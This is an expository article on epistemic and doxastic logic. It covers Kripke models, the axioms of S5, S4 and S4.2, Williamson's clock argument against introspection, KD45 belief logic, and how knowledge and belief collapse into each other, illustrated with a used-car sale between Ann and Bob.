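# Modal Logics of Knowledge, Belief and Trust among Interacting Agents

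## Background on possible worlds, modal operators and games

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge, and doxastic logic is the logic of belief. Both add operators to propositional logic (the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "if"). Each operator names an agent, meaning anyone or anything to which one ascribes knowledge, beliefs or choices. K_a stands for "agent a knows that" and B_a for "agent a believes that". These are modal operators, like "necessarily" and "possibly". Philosophers, economists and computer scientists use them mostly to reason about several agents who know different things, including different things about one another.

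A possible world is one complete way things might be, as far as the model describes them. For an agent with no information, every world is open, and learning something rules worlds out. An agent knows a statement when it is true in every world that the agent's information leaves open. For example, a buyer who has never looked under a car's bonnet leaves open a world where the engine is fine and a world where it is not, and knows only what is true in both.

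The English philosopher Ralph Strode wrote down general rules for reasoning about knowledge as early as 1387, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) dates the subject's formal study from work that Georg Henrik von Wright published in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) then supplied the interpretation in terms of possible worlds. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann brought an equivalent framework to his own field to prove a theorem about people who know each other's opinions. *Reasoning about Knowledge* (1995), by the computer scientists Ronald Fagin, Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi, has become a standard treatment of many agents at once.

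A used-car sale can illustrate possible worlds, modal operators and games. Ann owns a car that is either sound or faulty, each with probability 1/2. A sound car is worth 10 to Bob and 5 to Ann, and a faulty one is worth 2 to Bob and 1 to Ann. The price is 7. Ann knows whether the car is sound, but Bob does not.

### Formulas and models

The formal language starts from atoms, statements that the logic does not analyse any further. The car example needs only one: let s stand for "the car is sound". A compact rule then generates every formula:

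```
φ ::= p | ¬φ | (φ ∧ φ) | K_a φ | B_a φ
```

Here p is any atom, a is any agent, ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Every atom is a formula, and any formula can be used to build a longer one. The formula φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") abbreviates ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") abbreviates ¬φ ∨ ψ. The formula ¬K_a ¬φ means that agent a does not know that φ is false, so a considers φ possible.

K_a can go in front of any formula, including one that already contains a K. If a stands for Ann and b for Bob, K_b K_a s means "Bob knows that Ann knows that the car is sound". "Ann knows whether the car is sound" also needs no new symbol, because it means that she knows that it is sound or knows that it is not, K_a s ∨ K_a ¬s.

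Formulas get their truth values from a Kripke model, after the logician Saul Kripke. It has three parts:

- a non-empty set W of possible worlds;
- for each agent a, an accessibility relation R_a, which links a world w to a world v when a, in w, considers v possible;
- a valuation V, which assigns to each atom the set of worlds where that atom is true.

Truth is always truth at a world. Writing M, w ⊨ φ for "φ is true at world w of model M", the clauses run as follows ("iff" is short for "if and only if"):

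```
M, w ⊨ p        iff  w is in V(p)
M, w ⊨ ¬φ       iff  φ is not true at w
M, w ⊨ φ ∧ ψ    iff  φ and ψ are both true at w
M, w ⊨ K_a φ    iff  φ is true at every v with w R_a v
```

The clause for B_a φ is the same as the clause for K_a φ, except that it uses a separate accessibility relation for belief in place of R_a. Knowledge is always true, so R_a must link each world to itself. A belief relation need not do so, which allows agents to have false beliefs. For example, if Bob's belief relation leads from the faulty world only to the sound one, then in the faulty world he believes that the car is sound.

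Two worlds are enough to model the sale. The car is sound in w1 and faulty in w2. Bob cannot tell the worlds apart, so his relation links them in both directions. Ann can, so her relation links each world only to itself.

```
   w1 ————— b ————— w2
 s true           s false
```

(Each world also has a loop to itself for each agent, which such drawings usually leave out.)

The formula ¬K_b s, "Bob does not know that the car is sound", is true at w1 if K_b s is false there. K_b s requires s to be true at every world Bob considers possible from w1, namely w1 and w2. The car is sound at w1 but not at w2, so K_b s is false at w1 and ¬K_b s is true.

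"Bob knows that Ann knows whether it is sound" is written K_b(K_a s ∨ K_a ¬s) and is evaluated from the inside out. At w1 Ann considers only w1 possible, and s is true there, so K_a s holds. At w2 she considers only w2 possible, and s is false there, so K_a ¬s holds. The disjunction K_a s ∨ K_a ¬s is therefore true at both worlds Bob considers possible, so Bob knows it. He knows that Ann has the answer, but he does not know the answer himself, as the last row of the table shows.

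| Formula | w1 (sound) | w2 (faulty) |
|---|---|---|
| s | true | false |
| K_a s | true | false |
| K_a ¬s | false | true |
| K_a s ∨ K_a ¬s | true | true |
| K_b s | false | false |
| ¬K_b s | true | true |
| K_b(K_a s ∨ K_a ¬s) | true | true |
| K_b K_a s | false | false |

*An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues, 2015) shows that filling in such a table row by row, shorter formulas first, determines the truth of any formula of this kind in a finite model, in time polynomial in the size of the formula and the model. However, the models can be large. Even with a single agent, n atoms may require 2^n worlds.

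Aumann's version also represents knowledge, but without formulas. He gives each person a partition, a division of the worlds into non-overlapping cells, and the person learns only which cell contains the true world. An event is a set of worlds, and a person knows an event when it includes all of that person's cell. Person 1 knows that person 2 knows an event when the event includes every cell of person 2 that overlaps person 1's cell. Ann's cells are {w1} and {w2}, and Bob has the single cell {w1, w2}. Both of Ann's cells overlap Bob's, so the only event Bob knows that Ann knows is the trivial one containing both worlds. This agrees with the last row of the table.

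In the two-world model, Bob is ignorant at both worlds, so Ann knows that he is, and Bob knows that she knows it. The story of the sale doesn't require this. Ann might suspect that Bob has quietly had a mechanic look at the car. To allow for that, we can add a world w3 where the car is sound and Bob knows it. Bob's cells become {w1, w2} and {w3}, and Ann's become {w1, w3} and {w2}. At w1 Bob is still ignorant, but Ann no longer knows that he is, because she cannot exclude w3. The atom s is true at both w1 and w3, which differ only in what Bob knows, so a world is more than a list of plain facts. With two or more agents, no fixed finite number of worlds can represent every pattern of knowledge about knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes.

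### Valid, sound and complete

So far, truth has meant truth in one particular model. A formula is valid when it is true at every world of every model in some class, for instance every model in which each world is accessible from itself. K_a s ∨ ¬K_a s is valid in every class, since Ann either knows the car to be sound or does not. K_a s ∨ K_a ¬s is not valid in every class, even though it is true at both worlds of the car model. The corresponding formula for Bob is false at w1.

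The choice of class matters. "If Ann knows that φ, then φ" is valid when every world is accessible from itself, and otherwise it is not. One principle holds in every Kripke model whatever its relations look like:

```
K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ)
```

If φ → ψ and φ are both true at all the worlds Ann considers possible, ψ must be true at all of them too. Anyone who uses these models therefore accepts that agents know every implication of what they know.

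Validity is defined in terms of models, whereas theorems are derived from axioms and rules of inference, with no reference to worlds. A proof system is sound for a class of models if everything it proves is valid in that class, and complete if it proves everything that is valid there. S5, the standard logic of knowledge, is sound and complete for the models in which every agent's accessibility relation is an equivalence relation, meaning that each world is accessible from itself, accessibility runs in both directions, and any world accessible in two steps is accessible in one.

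Soundness is usually easier to prove than completeness. In *Epistemic logics*, Herzig (2017) proves soundness for S5 by induction on the length of a proof, checking that each axiom is true at an arbitrary world and that each rule leads from valid formulas only to valid formulas. One of his axioms, for example, is that an agent who knows φ and knows ψ knows "φ and ψ". This holds because if φ and ψ are both true at every accessible world, so is their conjunction. Completeness requires showing that every valid formula has a proof, which Herzig derives from a general theorem about modal logics. It is useful in practice because it guarantees that if a formula has no proof, some model contains a world where it is false.

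According to van Ditmarsch and colleagues, if a formula of length n can be true, it is true somewhere in a model with at most 2^n worlds. A computer can therefore always decide whether a formula is valid, though not always quickly. Herzig reports that for S5 with one agent, deciding whether a formula can be true is as hard as it is in propositional logic. With two or more agents, it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

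### Games and payoffs

Knowledge matters to Ann and Bob because they may act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game in strategic form by a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff function for each player. The payoff function assigns a number to every combination of actions, with higher numbers for outcomes the player prefers. Players in a strategic-form game choose simultaneously, which means that none of them knows the others' choices when making their own, even if they choose at different times.

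Payoffs in the car example are gains over not trading. If Ann sells Bob a sound car, she gains 7 − 5 = 2 and he gains 10 − 7 = 3. If she sells him a faulty one, she gains 7 − 1 = 6 and he gains 2 − 7 = −5. Without a sale, both get 0.

An expected payoff is the average of the payoffs in each case, weighted by the probability of that case. The probabilities have to fit what the agent knows. Usually, they are found by taking the probabilities from before anyone learned anything, keeping only the worlds in the agent's cell, and rescaling so that they sum to 1. Bob's cell contains both worlds, so he still gives each a probability of 1/2, while Ann's contains only one, to which she gives probability 1. If Ann offers the car whatever its condition, Bob's expected payoff from buying is ½ · 3 + ½ · (−5) = −1, so he does better to decline. More generally, if the car is sound with probability q, his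 expected payoff from buying is 3q − 5(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above 5/8.

In the strategic form of the sale, Ann chooses a plan that covers both kinds of car, and Bob decides in advance whether he would accept an offer. The table gives the expected payoffs at the original odds, with Ann's first.

| Ann's plan | Bob buys if offered | Bob declines |
|---|---|---|
| Offer in either case | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |
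| Offer only if sound | 1, 1.5 | 0, 0 |
| Offer only if faulty | 3, −2.5 | 0, 0 |
| Never offer | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

One action strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the textbook example, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it gives a player 1 more whatever the other does. No action strictly dominates another in the car table. Ann's plan of offering in either case is never worse for her than her other plans, but all four plans give her 0 when Bob declines, and a single tie rules out strict dominance.

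## Knowledge as truth in every world an agent cannot rule out

The truth clause for K_a determines what an agent knows in a given model, but not which models suit knowledge, because an accessibility relation can link worlds in any pattern. Logicians narrow the choice of models by asking which general principles knowledge obeys and what each principle requires of the relation.

### Four axioms

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
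|---|---|---|
| K, distribution | K_a(φ → ψ) → (K_a φ → K_a ψ) | If you know that φ implies ψ, and you know φ, you know ψ |
| T, truth | K_a φ → φ | If you know φ, φ is true |
| 4, positive introspection | K_a φ → K_a K_a φ | If you know φ, you know that you know it |
| 5, negative introspection | ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a φ | If you don't know φ, you know that you don't |

The names are historical, and the letter K names both an axiom and an operator. A full proof system also includes the truths of propositional logic, the rule that φ and φ → ψ together yield ψ, and the rule that agents know every provable formula. Like axiom K, this last rule holds for any accessibility relation. A later section examines the idealised reasoners that result.

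T, 4 and 5 do depend on the relation. To state how, it helps to separate a model's worlds and relations, which logicians call its frame, from its valuation. An axiom is valid on a frame if every instance of it is true at every world, whichever atoms are true where. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the property that each axiom expresses:

- T is valid exactly when the relation is reflexive: every world is accessible from itself.
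- 4 is valid exactly when it is transitive: if w leads to v and v leads to u, then w leads to u.
- 5 is valid exactly when it is Euclidean: if w leads to both v and u, then v leads to u.

The proof for axiom 4 shows how such results work. Suppose the relation is transitive and K_a φ is true at w. Let v be any world accessible from w, and u any world accessible from v. By transitivity, u is accessible from w, so φ is true at u. Since u was arbitrary, K_a φ is true at v, and since v was arbitrary, K_a K_a φ is true at w.

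Suppose the relation is not transitive, so that w leads to v and v leads to u, but w does not lead to u. Let the atom p be false at u and true everywhere else. Then K_a p is true at w, because w does not lead to u, but false at v, because v does lead to u. So K_a K_a p is false at w, and axiom 4 fails.

The same construction works for the other two. If a world is not accessible from itself, let p be false only there, and the agent "knows" a falsehood at that world. If v and u are accessible from w but u is not accessible from v, let p be false only at u. At w the agent does not know p, but she considers v possible, and at v she does know p, so 5 fails.

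### From axioms to partitions

T and 5 together make the relation an equivalence relation. Suppose w leads to v. By T, w leads to itself, so by the Euclidean property (with w in the place of u), v leads back to w. The relation is therefore symmetric. Now suppose w leads to v and v leads to u. By symmetry, v leads to w. Since v leads to both w and u, the Euclidean property implies that w leads to u. The relation is therefore transitive, so axiom 4 follows from T and 5. Many presentations of S5 list 4 anyway, because it is a substantial claim about knowledge and worth stating explicitly.

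An equivalence relation sorts the worlds into cells. The cell of w contains every world accessible from w, and by symmetry and transitivity any two cells that share a world are identical. Conversely, anyone who starts with a partition can link two worlds whenever they lie in the same cell, and the result is an equivalence relation. Write P_a(w) for agent a's cell at w, and ‖φ‖ for the set of worlds where φ is true. Then:

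```
K_a φ is true at w   iff   P_a(w) ⊆ ‖φ‖
```

An agent knows φ when φ is true in every world the agent cannot rule out. This is Aumann's definition of knowing an event, where the event is ‖φ‖, the set of worlds in which φ is true. S5 and the partition model used in economics are the same theory in different notation, so an economist who uses a partition accepts both positive and negative introspection.

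An agent knows what she knows and what she doesn't know because her cell is the same at every world inside it. If she knows φ at one of those worlds, she knows it at all of them, and likewise if she doesn't. In the three-world version of the car sale, Bob's cells are {w1, w2} and {w3}, and the car is sound at w1 and w3. At w1 and w2 Bob does not know that the car is sound, and since those are the only worlds he considers possible there, he knows that he does not know. At w3 he knows that the car is sound, and he knows that he knows.

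Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that with only one agent, every S5 formula is equivalent to one in which no K occurs inside another. An agent's knowledge about her own knowledge therefore adds no information in S5, and nested operators matter only when they concern another agent's knowledge.

### False beliefs and axiom 5

Suppose Bob sends Ann's car to a garage, which mixes up two files and reports that the car is sound when it is faulty. Bob believes that the car is sound, but he does not know it, because it is false. By axiom 5 he should know that he does not know it, but he is quite sure that he does. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, describe this as the standard intuitive argument against negative introspection.

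S5 in fact implies something more striking:

```
¬φ → K_a ¬K_a φ
```

If φ is false, then by T the agent does not know it, and by 5 she knows that she does not. Hendricks and Symons (2006), in *Where's the Bridge?*, borrow the phrase "truly Socratic person" for such an agent, who always knows when she does not know something. She never mistakes a false belief for knowledge. The next section shows that, with a few further assumptions about belief, knowledge and belief become equivalent.

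A model with a one-way link describes Bob better. Let g be the world where the garage examined Ann's car and found it sound, and f the world where it mixed up the files and the car is faulty.

```
    f ————— b ————▶ g
 s false          s true
```

Suppose a car is faulty in world f and sound in world g. At f, Bob considers both worlds possible, and at g he considers only g possible. At g he therefore knows that the car is sound, but at f he does not. Since he considers g possible at f, he also does not know at f that he lacks this knowledge. This violates axiom 5, which says that agents know what they do not know, and it can happen because the accessibility relation is not Euclidean. The relation is reflexive and transitive, so axioms T (whatever is known is true) and 4 (agents know what they know) still hold.

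Hintikka rejected 5 because of a similar asymmetry. On his account, an agent's alternatives are situations in which she knows at least as much as she does now. A situation where she has learned something new is an alternative to the present one, but not vice versa. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) uses models of this kind, in which the agent has at least as much information about strategies in every accessible state as in the current one. There too, 4 is valid and 5 is not.

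A defender of S5 would object to the one-way link because the garage's report reads the same at f and at g. If Bob can't exclude g when he is in f, he shouldn't be able to exclude f when he is in g. Linking the worlds in both directions restores axiom 5, but it also means that Bob doesn't know the car is sound even at g, where a competent garage examined it and gave the right answer. Most people would say that he does know. S5 avoids overconfident agents by setting a higher bar for knowledge than ordinary speakers do.

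Leaving f out of the model would restore Bob's knowledge, but the model could then not represent his mistake. Hendricks and Symons see the choice of worlds as part of epistemology's long-standing debate about scepticism. No one can exclude every conceivable error, so any theory on which people know things has to set some possibilities aside, and stronger axioms require it to set aside more.

### Inexact observation and axiom 4

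Axiom 4 looks safer. Hintikka argued for it by saying that someone who claims to know φ commits herself to φ whatever she may learn later. She therefore still knows φ in all her alternatives, so she knows that she knows it. Hendricks and Symons record Kripke's objection that, on this view, a person who knows φ has to treat any evidence against it as misleading, which looks more like stubbornness than knowledge.

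Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give an example that counts directly against axiom 4. A pupil cannot answer a question, then answers it correctly after some further questions. Apparently she knew the answer all along without being aware that she did. The example does not seriously threaten the axiom, since a defender can restrict it to agents who have thought about what they know.

Timothy Williamson's argument in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) is much harder to answer, because it applies to agents who reflect as carefully as they like. *Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* sets it out with a clock that has no marks for hours or minutes. Suppose that Bob sees it from a distance while the hands point to 12:17. He can't read the exact time, but he learns that it is 12:16, 12:17 or 12:18. Let p_i stand for "the clock points to i minutes past twelve". The argument has three premises:

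1. K_b ¬p_0. After looking, Bob knows that the clock does not point to 12:00.
2. K_b(K_b ¬p_i → ¬p_(i+1)), for each i. Bob knows that if he knows the clock does not point to minute i, then it does not point to the next minute either. His eyesight has a margin for error of one minute, so if the clock did point to minute i+1, he could not exclude minute i. He is aware of this.
3. K_b φ → K_b K_b φ. This is axiom 4, which Williamson assumes in order to refute it.

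From premises 1 and 3, Bob knows that he knows that the clock does not point to 12:00. By premise 2, he also knows that if he knows this, the clock does not point to 12:01. Axiom K then gives K_b ¬p_1. Repeating the three steps gives K_b ¬p_2, and after seventeen rounds K_b ¬p_17. By T, the clock does not point to 12:17, which contradicts the fact that it does.

Something has to go, and Williamson gives up 4. He defends premise 2 with a safety condition on knowledge: a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong about it in a very similar case. If Bob could know that the clock is not at minute i while it stood at i+1, he would have held the same belief, falsely, a minute earlier. The model that results is a chain, in which each world leads to itself and its neighbours:

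```
 … ——— 15 ——— 16 ——— 17 ——— 18 ——— 19 ——— …
```

At 12:17 Bob considers 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18 possible, so he knows that the time is not 12:15. He would not know this at 12:16, which he considers possible, so he does not know that he knows it. The accessibility relation is reflexive and symmetric but not transitive, so axiom 4 fails. Axiom 5 also fails because the relation is not Euclidean: 12:16 and 12:18 are both accessible from 12:17, but 12:18 is not accessible from 12:16.

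Most critics object to premise 2. In *Are We Luminous?*, Srinivasan reports their complaint that it depends on either an implausible version of the safety condition or sorites reasoning, by which removing one grain at a time seems never to destroy a heap. She defends the premise by reworking Williamson's own argument for it. In *The KK-principle, margins for error, and safety*, Ramachandran (2012) considers three strategies for showing that 4 fails even in the most favourable circumstances. He rejects all three and argues that the case against the third also gives a positive reason to accept 4 in those circumstances. Giving up axiom K would also block the derivation, but it would mean giving up Kripke models.

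Suppose 4 holds and, after looking at the clock, Bob can rule out every time except 12:16, 12:17 and 12:18. He then knows that it is not 12:15 and, by 4, knows that he knows this. If premise 2 held for i = 15, he would also know that it is not 12:16, but he has not ruled out that time. Anyone who keeps 4 must therefore allow that Bob could know it is not 12:15 when the clock shows 12:16.

*Inexact Knowledge and Dynamic Introspection* argues for allowing this. Suppose the clock points to 12:17 and a truthful oracle tells Bob that the time is not between 12:00 and 12:16. Bob then knows that it is not 12:16, so premise 2 is false. The margin for error therefore applies to knowledge gained by inexact observation, not to knowledge in general. Williamson can reply that every K in his argument refers to what Bob knows just after looking, and the paper concedes that the oracle alone does not refute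 him.

Its main proposal is to model the look as an event that changes what Bob knows. It rejects the principle [p]K_b p → K_b [p]K_b p, where [p] means "after a true experience that p". Even if an experience would give Bob knowledge, he may not know beforehand that it would. This is consistent with 4, because he can lack this foresight and still know, at each moment, what he knows at that moment. The approach fits cases like the oracle well, but it is less clear why Bob's knowledge after a blurry look should have a sharp boundary when his eyesight doesn't.

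### Weaker logics

Dropping 5 from S5 while keeping 4 gives S4, the logic of reflexive and transitive relations. The garage model with its one-way link is an S4 model. When an S4 agent knows something, she knows that she knows it, but she may also wrongly think she knows something.

S4 also permits a stranger state of mind. Suppose Bob's present world leads to one world where he knows that the car is sound and to another where he knows that it is faulty, and neither of these leads anywhere but to itself. Then, for all he knows, he knows that the car is sound, and for all he knows, he knows that it isn't. The logic S4.2 excludes this by adding one axiom:

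```
.2    ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ
```

Under axiom .2, if an agent considers it possible that she knows φ, then she knows that she does not know φ to be false. The corresponding property of the accessibility relation is confluence, which means that any two worlds accessible from the same world both lead to some common world. In the garage model, f leads to f and g, and both lead to g, so .2 holds.

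As *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* (2016) recounts, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker began with S4 for knowledge and added axioms that link it to belief in the sense of subjective certainty, and .2 followed from the combination. *Stalnaker's Epistemic Logic in Isabelle/HOL* (2024), which formalises the system in a proof assistant, confirms that its theorems about knowledge alone are exactly those of S4.2. Stalnaker rejected 5 and accepted 4 only "provisionally", according to *Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection*, which proves that dropping 4 from his axioms leaves the logic of belief unchanged. His logic of belief can therefore stand even if Williamson's clock argument against 4 succeeds.

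| Logic | Axioms | Relation | What it allows beyond the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 | K, T, 5 (4 follows) | equivalence | – |
| S4.2 | K, T, 4, .2 | reflexive, transitive, confluent | not knowing φ without knowing that one doesn't |
| S4 | K, T, 4 | reflexive, transitive | considering it possible that one knows φ, and possible that one knows ¬φ |
| T | K, T | reflexive | knowing φ without knowing that one knows it |

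Philosophers have not agreed on a single logic of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the use of S4.2 as a logic of knowledge to Wolfgang Lenzen in 1978, and others have argued for systems between S4.2 and S5. One such system, S4.4, restricts negative introspection to true statements, so if φ is true and you don't know it, you know that you don't know it.

Halpern and colleagues show that S4.4 is the logic that results from defining knowledge as true belief. They count this against S4.4 and every weaker logic, since all their theorems hold under a definition that epistemologists reject. The objection has less force against S4.2. Suppose we add to the garage model a world l, where the garage mixed up the files but Ann's car happens to be sound. In f and l Bob considers all three worlds possible, and in g he considers only g possible. At l he correctly believes that the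 car is sound, but he does not know it, because he can't exclude f. This is an S4.2 model, so S4.2 allows lucky true beliefs that are not knowledge, though its axioms don't explain what the lucky believer is missing.

### Knowledge as available information

People who use S5 despite these objections usually mean something narrower by "know". In their sense, an agent knows φ if the information available to her implies φ, even if she has not worked it out or thought about it. Two worlds are linked when she has the same information in both, and this relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive by definition.

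This suits distributed computing, where several processors each have access to part of a system. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe two processors, a and b, and three variables, x, y and z, each equal to 0 or 1. Processor a can read x and y, and b can read y and z. Writing a state as three digits, a cannot distinguish 010 from 011, and b cannot distinguish 010 from 110. Each processor's readings divide the eight states into four cells of two. In state 010, a knows that y is 1 and that b knows z, but a does not know z itself. Knowledge here is what a processor's readings guarantee. A processor holds no opinions that could be false, so the objection to 5 does not apply.

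Card games work the same way. In another of their examples, Alice and Betty each draw three cards from a pack of seven and Eve gets the last one. Of the 140 possible deals, Alice's hand leaves 4 open and Eve's card leaves 20. As long as everyone knows the pack and sees her own hand correctly, each of a player's cells contains the deals that give her the same hand, and S5 describes exactly what she can know from the cards.

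Databases give another reason to adopt axiom 5, as Hendricks and Symons note. A program can search its records, fail to find φ, and conclude that it does not know φ. This works only if the records contain everything the program knows. The records must also be true, because a false entry would violate axiom T.

Whether the information reading leads to S5 depends on what counts as information. *Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* mentions an informal account on which people know whatever their evidence entails. If Bob's evidence is that the report reads "sound", he has the same evidence at f and g, and S5 applies. If his evidence at g is that the garage examined Ann's car and found it sound, he has no such evidence at f. The link then runs only from f to g, and axiom 5 fails.

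The clock raises the same problem. A modeller can restore S5 by including in each world how the clock looks to Bob, and putting two worlds in the same cell when it looks the same to him in both. Bob then knows that the time is between 12:16 and 12:18, and knows that he knows it. This model suits a camera with a digital display, but it suits Bob only if he can tell exactly how the clock looks to him, and someone persuaded by Williamson will doubt that he can.

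S5 is least suited to explaining what people do when they are wrong. On the information reading, it correctly implies that the garage's report does not settle whether the car is sound, and that a perfectly careful Bob would know this. But the actual Bob trusts the report and pays 7 for a car worth 2 to him.

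## Belief and how it differs from knowledge

Beliefs can be false, as Bob's was when the garage mixed up its files, so a logic of belief has to do without axiom T. But dropping T and adding nothing would allow an agent to believe everything at once. Logicians usually ask for consistency instead:

```
D    B_a φ → ¬B_a ¬φ
```

Under axiom D, an agent who believes φ does not also believe that φ is false. The axiom is valid exactly when the belief relation is serial, meaning that every world has at least one accessible world. At a world with no accessible worlds, the agent would believe every formula, including contradictions, because every formula would be vacuously true at all accessible worlds.

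KD45, the standard logic of belief, consists of distribution (K), D and the two introspection axioms 4 and 5, with B_a in place of K_a. Its relations are serial, transitive and Euclidean. Let C be the set of worlds that an agent's belief relation reaches from a world w. C is not empty because the relation is serial, and the other two properties ensure that every world in C reaches exactly the worlds in C. C is therefore like an information cell in S5, except that w may lie outside it, so an agent can have false beliefs about the world but not about what she believes.

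In the garage example, Bob's belief relation leads from f, the world where the mix-up happened, to g, where the report is right, and from g to itself.

```
    f ————— b ————▶ g
 s false          s true
```

This is the drawing of Bob's knowledge from the last section with the loop at f removed. At f the only world Bob considers possible is g, so B_b s is true there and s is false. B_b(B_b s → s) is also true at f, meaning Bob believes that if he believes the car is sound, it is sound. KD45 makes this a theorem for every agent and every formula, because each world in C leads to itself. An agent's false beliefs therefore look true to that agent. *Principles of Knowledge, Belief and Conditional Belief* (Aucher 2014) concludes that a logic of belief written from the agent's own point of view would be S5.

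Such a model does not by itself determine what Bob knows. We can add a world h, which leads only to itself, where the car is sound and Bob watched a mechanic take the engine apart. If knowledge is true belief, then at both g and h Bob knows that the car is sound. If we instead extend the belief relation until it is an equivalence relation, f and g fall into the same cell, and he knows it only at h. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophical Aspects of Multi-Modal Logic* uses a model with this structure to show that the two definitions give different results. Halpern and colleagues prove that no set of axioms contained in S5 makes knowledge explicitly definable from belief. Logicians therefore often keep K and B as separate operators and look for principles that connect them.

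### How knowledge and belief collapse

Two such principles look harmless:

```
KB    K_a φ → B_a φ          agents believe whatever they know
FB    B_a φ → B_a K_a φ      agents believe that they know whatever they believe
```

FB, short for "full belief", suits only one sense of "belief". Lenzen distinguished thinking something more probable than not from being certain of it. A mathematician who has checked a conjecture in a thousand cases may think it probably true without believing that she knows it. Once she has a proof and has gone over it several times, she is certain and takes herself to know, though the proof might still contain a mistake.

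Now assume KB and FB, with S5 for knowledge and axiom D for belief, and suppose that Bob believes p.

```
1.  B_b p            assumption
2.  B_b K_b p        from 1 by FB
3.  ¬K_b p           supposition, for contradiction
4.  K_b ¬K_b p       from 3 by axiom 5
5.  B_b ¬K_b p       from 4 by KB
6.  ¬B_b K_b p       from 5 by axiom D
```

Lines 2 and 6 contradict each other, so line 3 is false and Bob knows p. By T, p is true. Since p was arbitrary, Bob knows everything he believes, and by KB he believes everything he knows. The knowledge and belief operators are therefore equivalent, and nobody can have a false belief.

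In *Should Knowledge Entail Belief?*, Halpern traces the argument to Lenzen's 1978 work. Lines 3 to 6 prove B_a K_a φ → K_a φ without using FB, so even without that axiom nobody can mistakenly believe that she knows something. Aucher notes that this theorem already holds in the first logic to combine the two operators, which Kraus and Lehmann published in 1986. He also reports a result by Wiebe van der Hoek that D, 5, KB and FB together produce the collapse, but any three of them allow a model in which knowledge and belief differ.

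### Which premise to give up

Hardly anyone rejects axiom D, since an agent who is certain of both a statement and its negation is certain of everything. Each of the other three axioms has critics.

Giving up FB allows a simple model. For a single agent, take a set W of worlds that the agent's information leaves open and a smaller set W′ of those worlds that she takes seriously. She knows what is true throughout W and believes what is true throughout W′. With W = {f, g} and W′ = {g}, Bob believes that the car is sound but does not know it. He also knows, and so believes, that he doesn't know it. Halpern has most sympathy with this approach because it is easy to apply. Bob seems odd if "know" has its everyday sense, because he is certain that the car is sound but denies knowing it. He doesn't seem odd if knowledge is what his information guarantees, because he can be quite sure the garage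 got it right and still grant that a report alone doesn't exclude a mix-up.

Fewer people want to give up KB, because most philosophers count belief as part of knowledge. Frans Voorbraak drops the axiom for what he calls objective knowledge, which he ascribes to anything that processes information, including thermostats. A thermostat can carry information about the temperature without believing anything.

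Halpern keeps KB only for plain facts, meaning formulas without K or B. He also changes the model of W and W′ so that Bob's beliefs are evaluated after discarding every world outside W′. Any K inside a B then depends only on the worlds in W′. At f, Bob believes that he knows the car is sound, because it is sound throughout W′. He still knows that he doesn't know it, because f is in W, but he does not believe that he doesn't know it, so the derivation fails at line 5. Aucher finds the restriction "a bit ad hoc". Halpern defends it by arguing that the usual arguments for KB concern plain facts, and that it is unclear what would justify a belief such as "I do not know p".

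That leaves axiom 5, which Aucher considers the most reasonable premise to drop. For human agents this seems right. Line 4 requires Bob, misled by the garage, to know that he doesn't know, and the last section gave reasons to reject that independently of the collapse. For processors and card players, where S5 follows from the meaning of "information", FB is the better premise to drop.

### Stalnaker's combined logic

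Stalnaker (2006), in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, keeps FB, because he means certainty by "belief", and gives up 5. To S4 he adds KB, FB, D, and the principle that agents know what they believe and what they don't:

```
B_a φ → K_a B_a φ          ¬B_a φ → K_a ¬B_a φ
```

From these he derives a definition of belief in terms of knowledge:

```
B_a φ ↔ ¬K_a ¬K_a φ
```

An agent believes something exactly when she does not know that she doesn't know it. Both directions have short proofs. Suppose Ann believes φ. By FB, she believes that she knows φ. If she also knew that she didn't know φ, then by KB she would believe that she didn't know φ, and D rules out holding both beliefs. So she does not know that she doesn't know φ. Conversely, suppose Ann does not believe φ. Then she knows that she doesn't believe it. By KB, anyone who does not believe φ does not know φ, and since this is provable,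 Ann knows it too. She therefore knows that she doesn't know φ.

The definition also explains where the logic S4.2 comes from. Replacing each B_a in axiom D with ¬K_a ¬K_a gives ¬K_a ¬K_a φ → K_a ¬K_a ¬φ, which is axiom .2. In Stalnaker's system, .2 is the requirement that beliefs be consistent, written in terms of knowledge.

In the last section's S4 model of the garage, Bob can't exclude g when he is at f, and at g he would know that the car is sound. So at f he doesn't know that he doesn't know it, which by the definition means he believes it. The same reasoning applied to other formulas shows that he believes exactly what is true at g, as in the KD45 model at the start of this section. The relation for knowledge is therefore enough to define both knowledge and belief.

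The definition depends on the principle that agents know what they don't believe. *A Topological Completeness Theorem for a weak Version of Stalnaker's Logic* drops this principle, and a single knowledge operator is then compatible with a family of belief operators. This is consistent with the proof above, where only the second direction uses the principle.

*Logic and Topology for Knowledge, Knowability, and Belief* makes a different complaint, that the axioms use K for two senses of knowledge. One is the information reading from the last section, on which someone whose height measurement rules out six feet knows that she is shorter than that. KB is plausible for knowledge in this sense, but FB is less so. She may be certain that she is under five feet eleven because her brother is that tall and she has always been shorter than him, without supposing that her measurement proves it. Defenders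 of FB have to let K cover more than the evidence in hand establishes, for example whatever further evidence could establish.

### Plausibility orders

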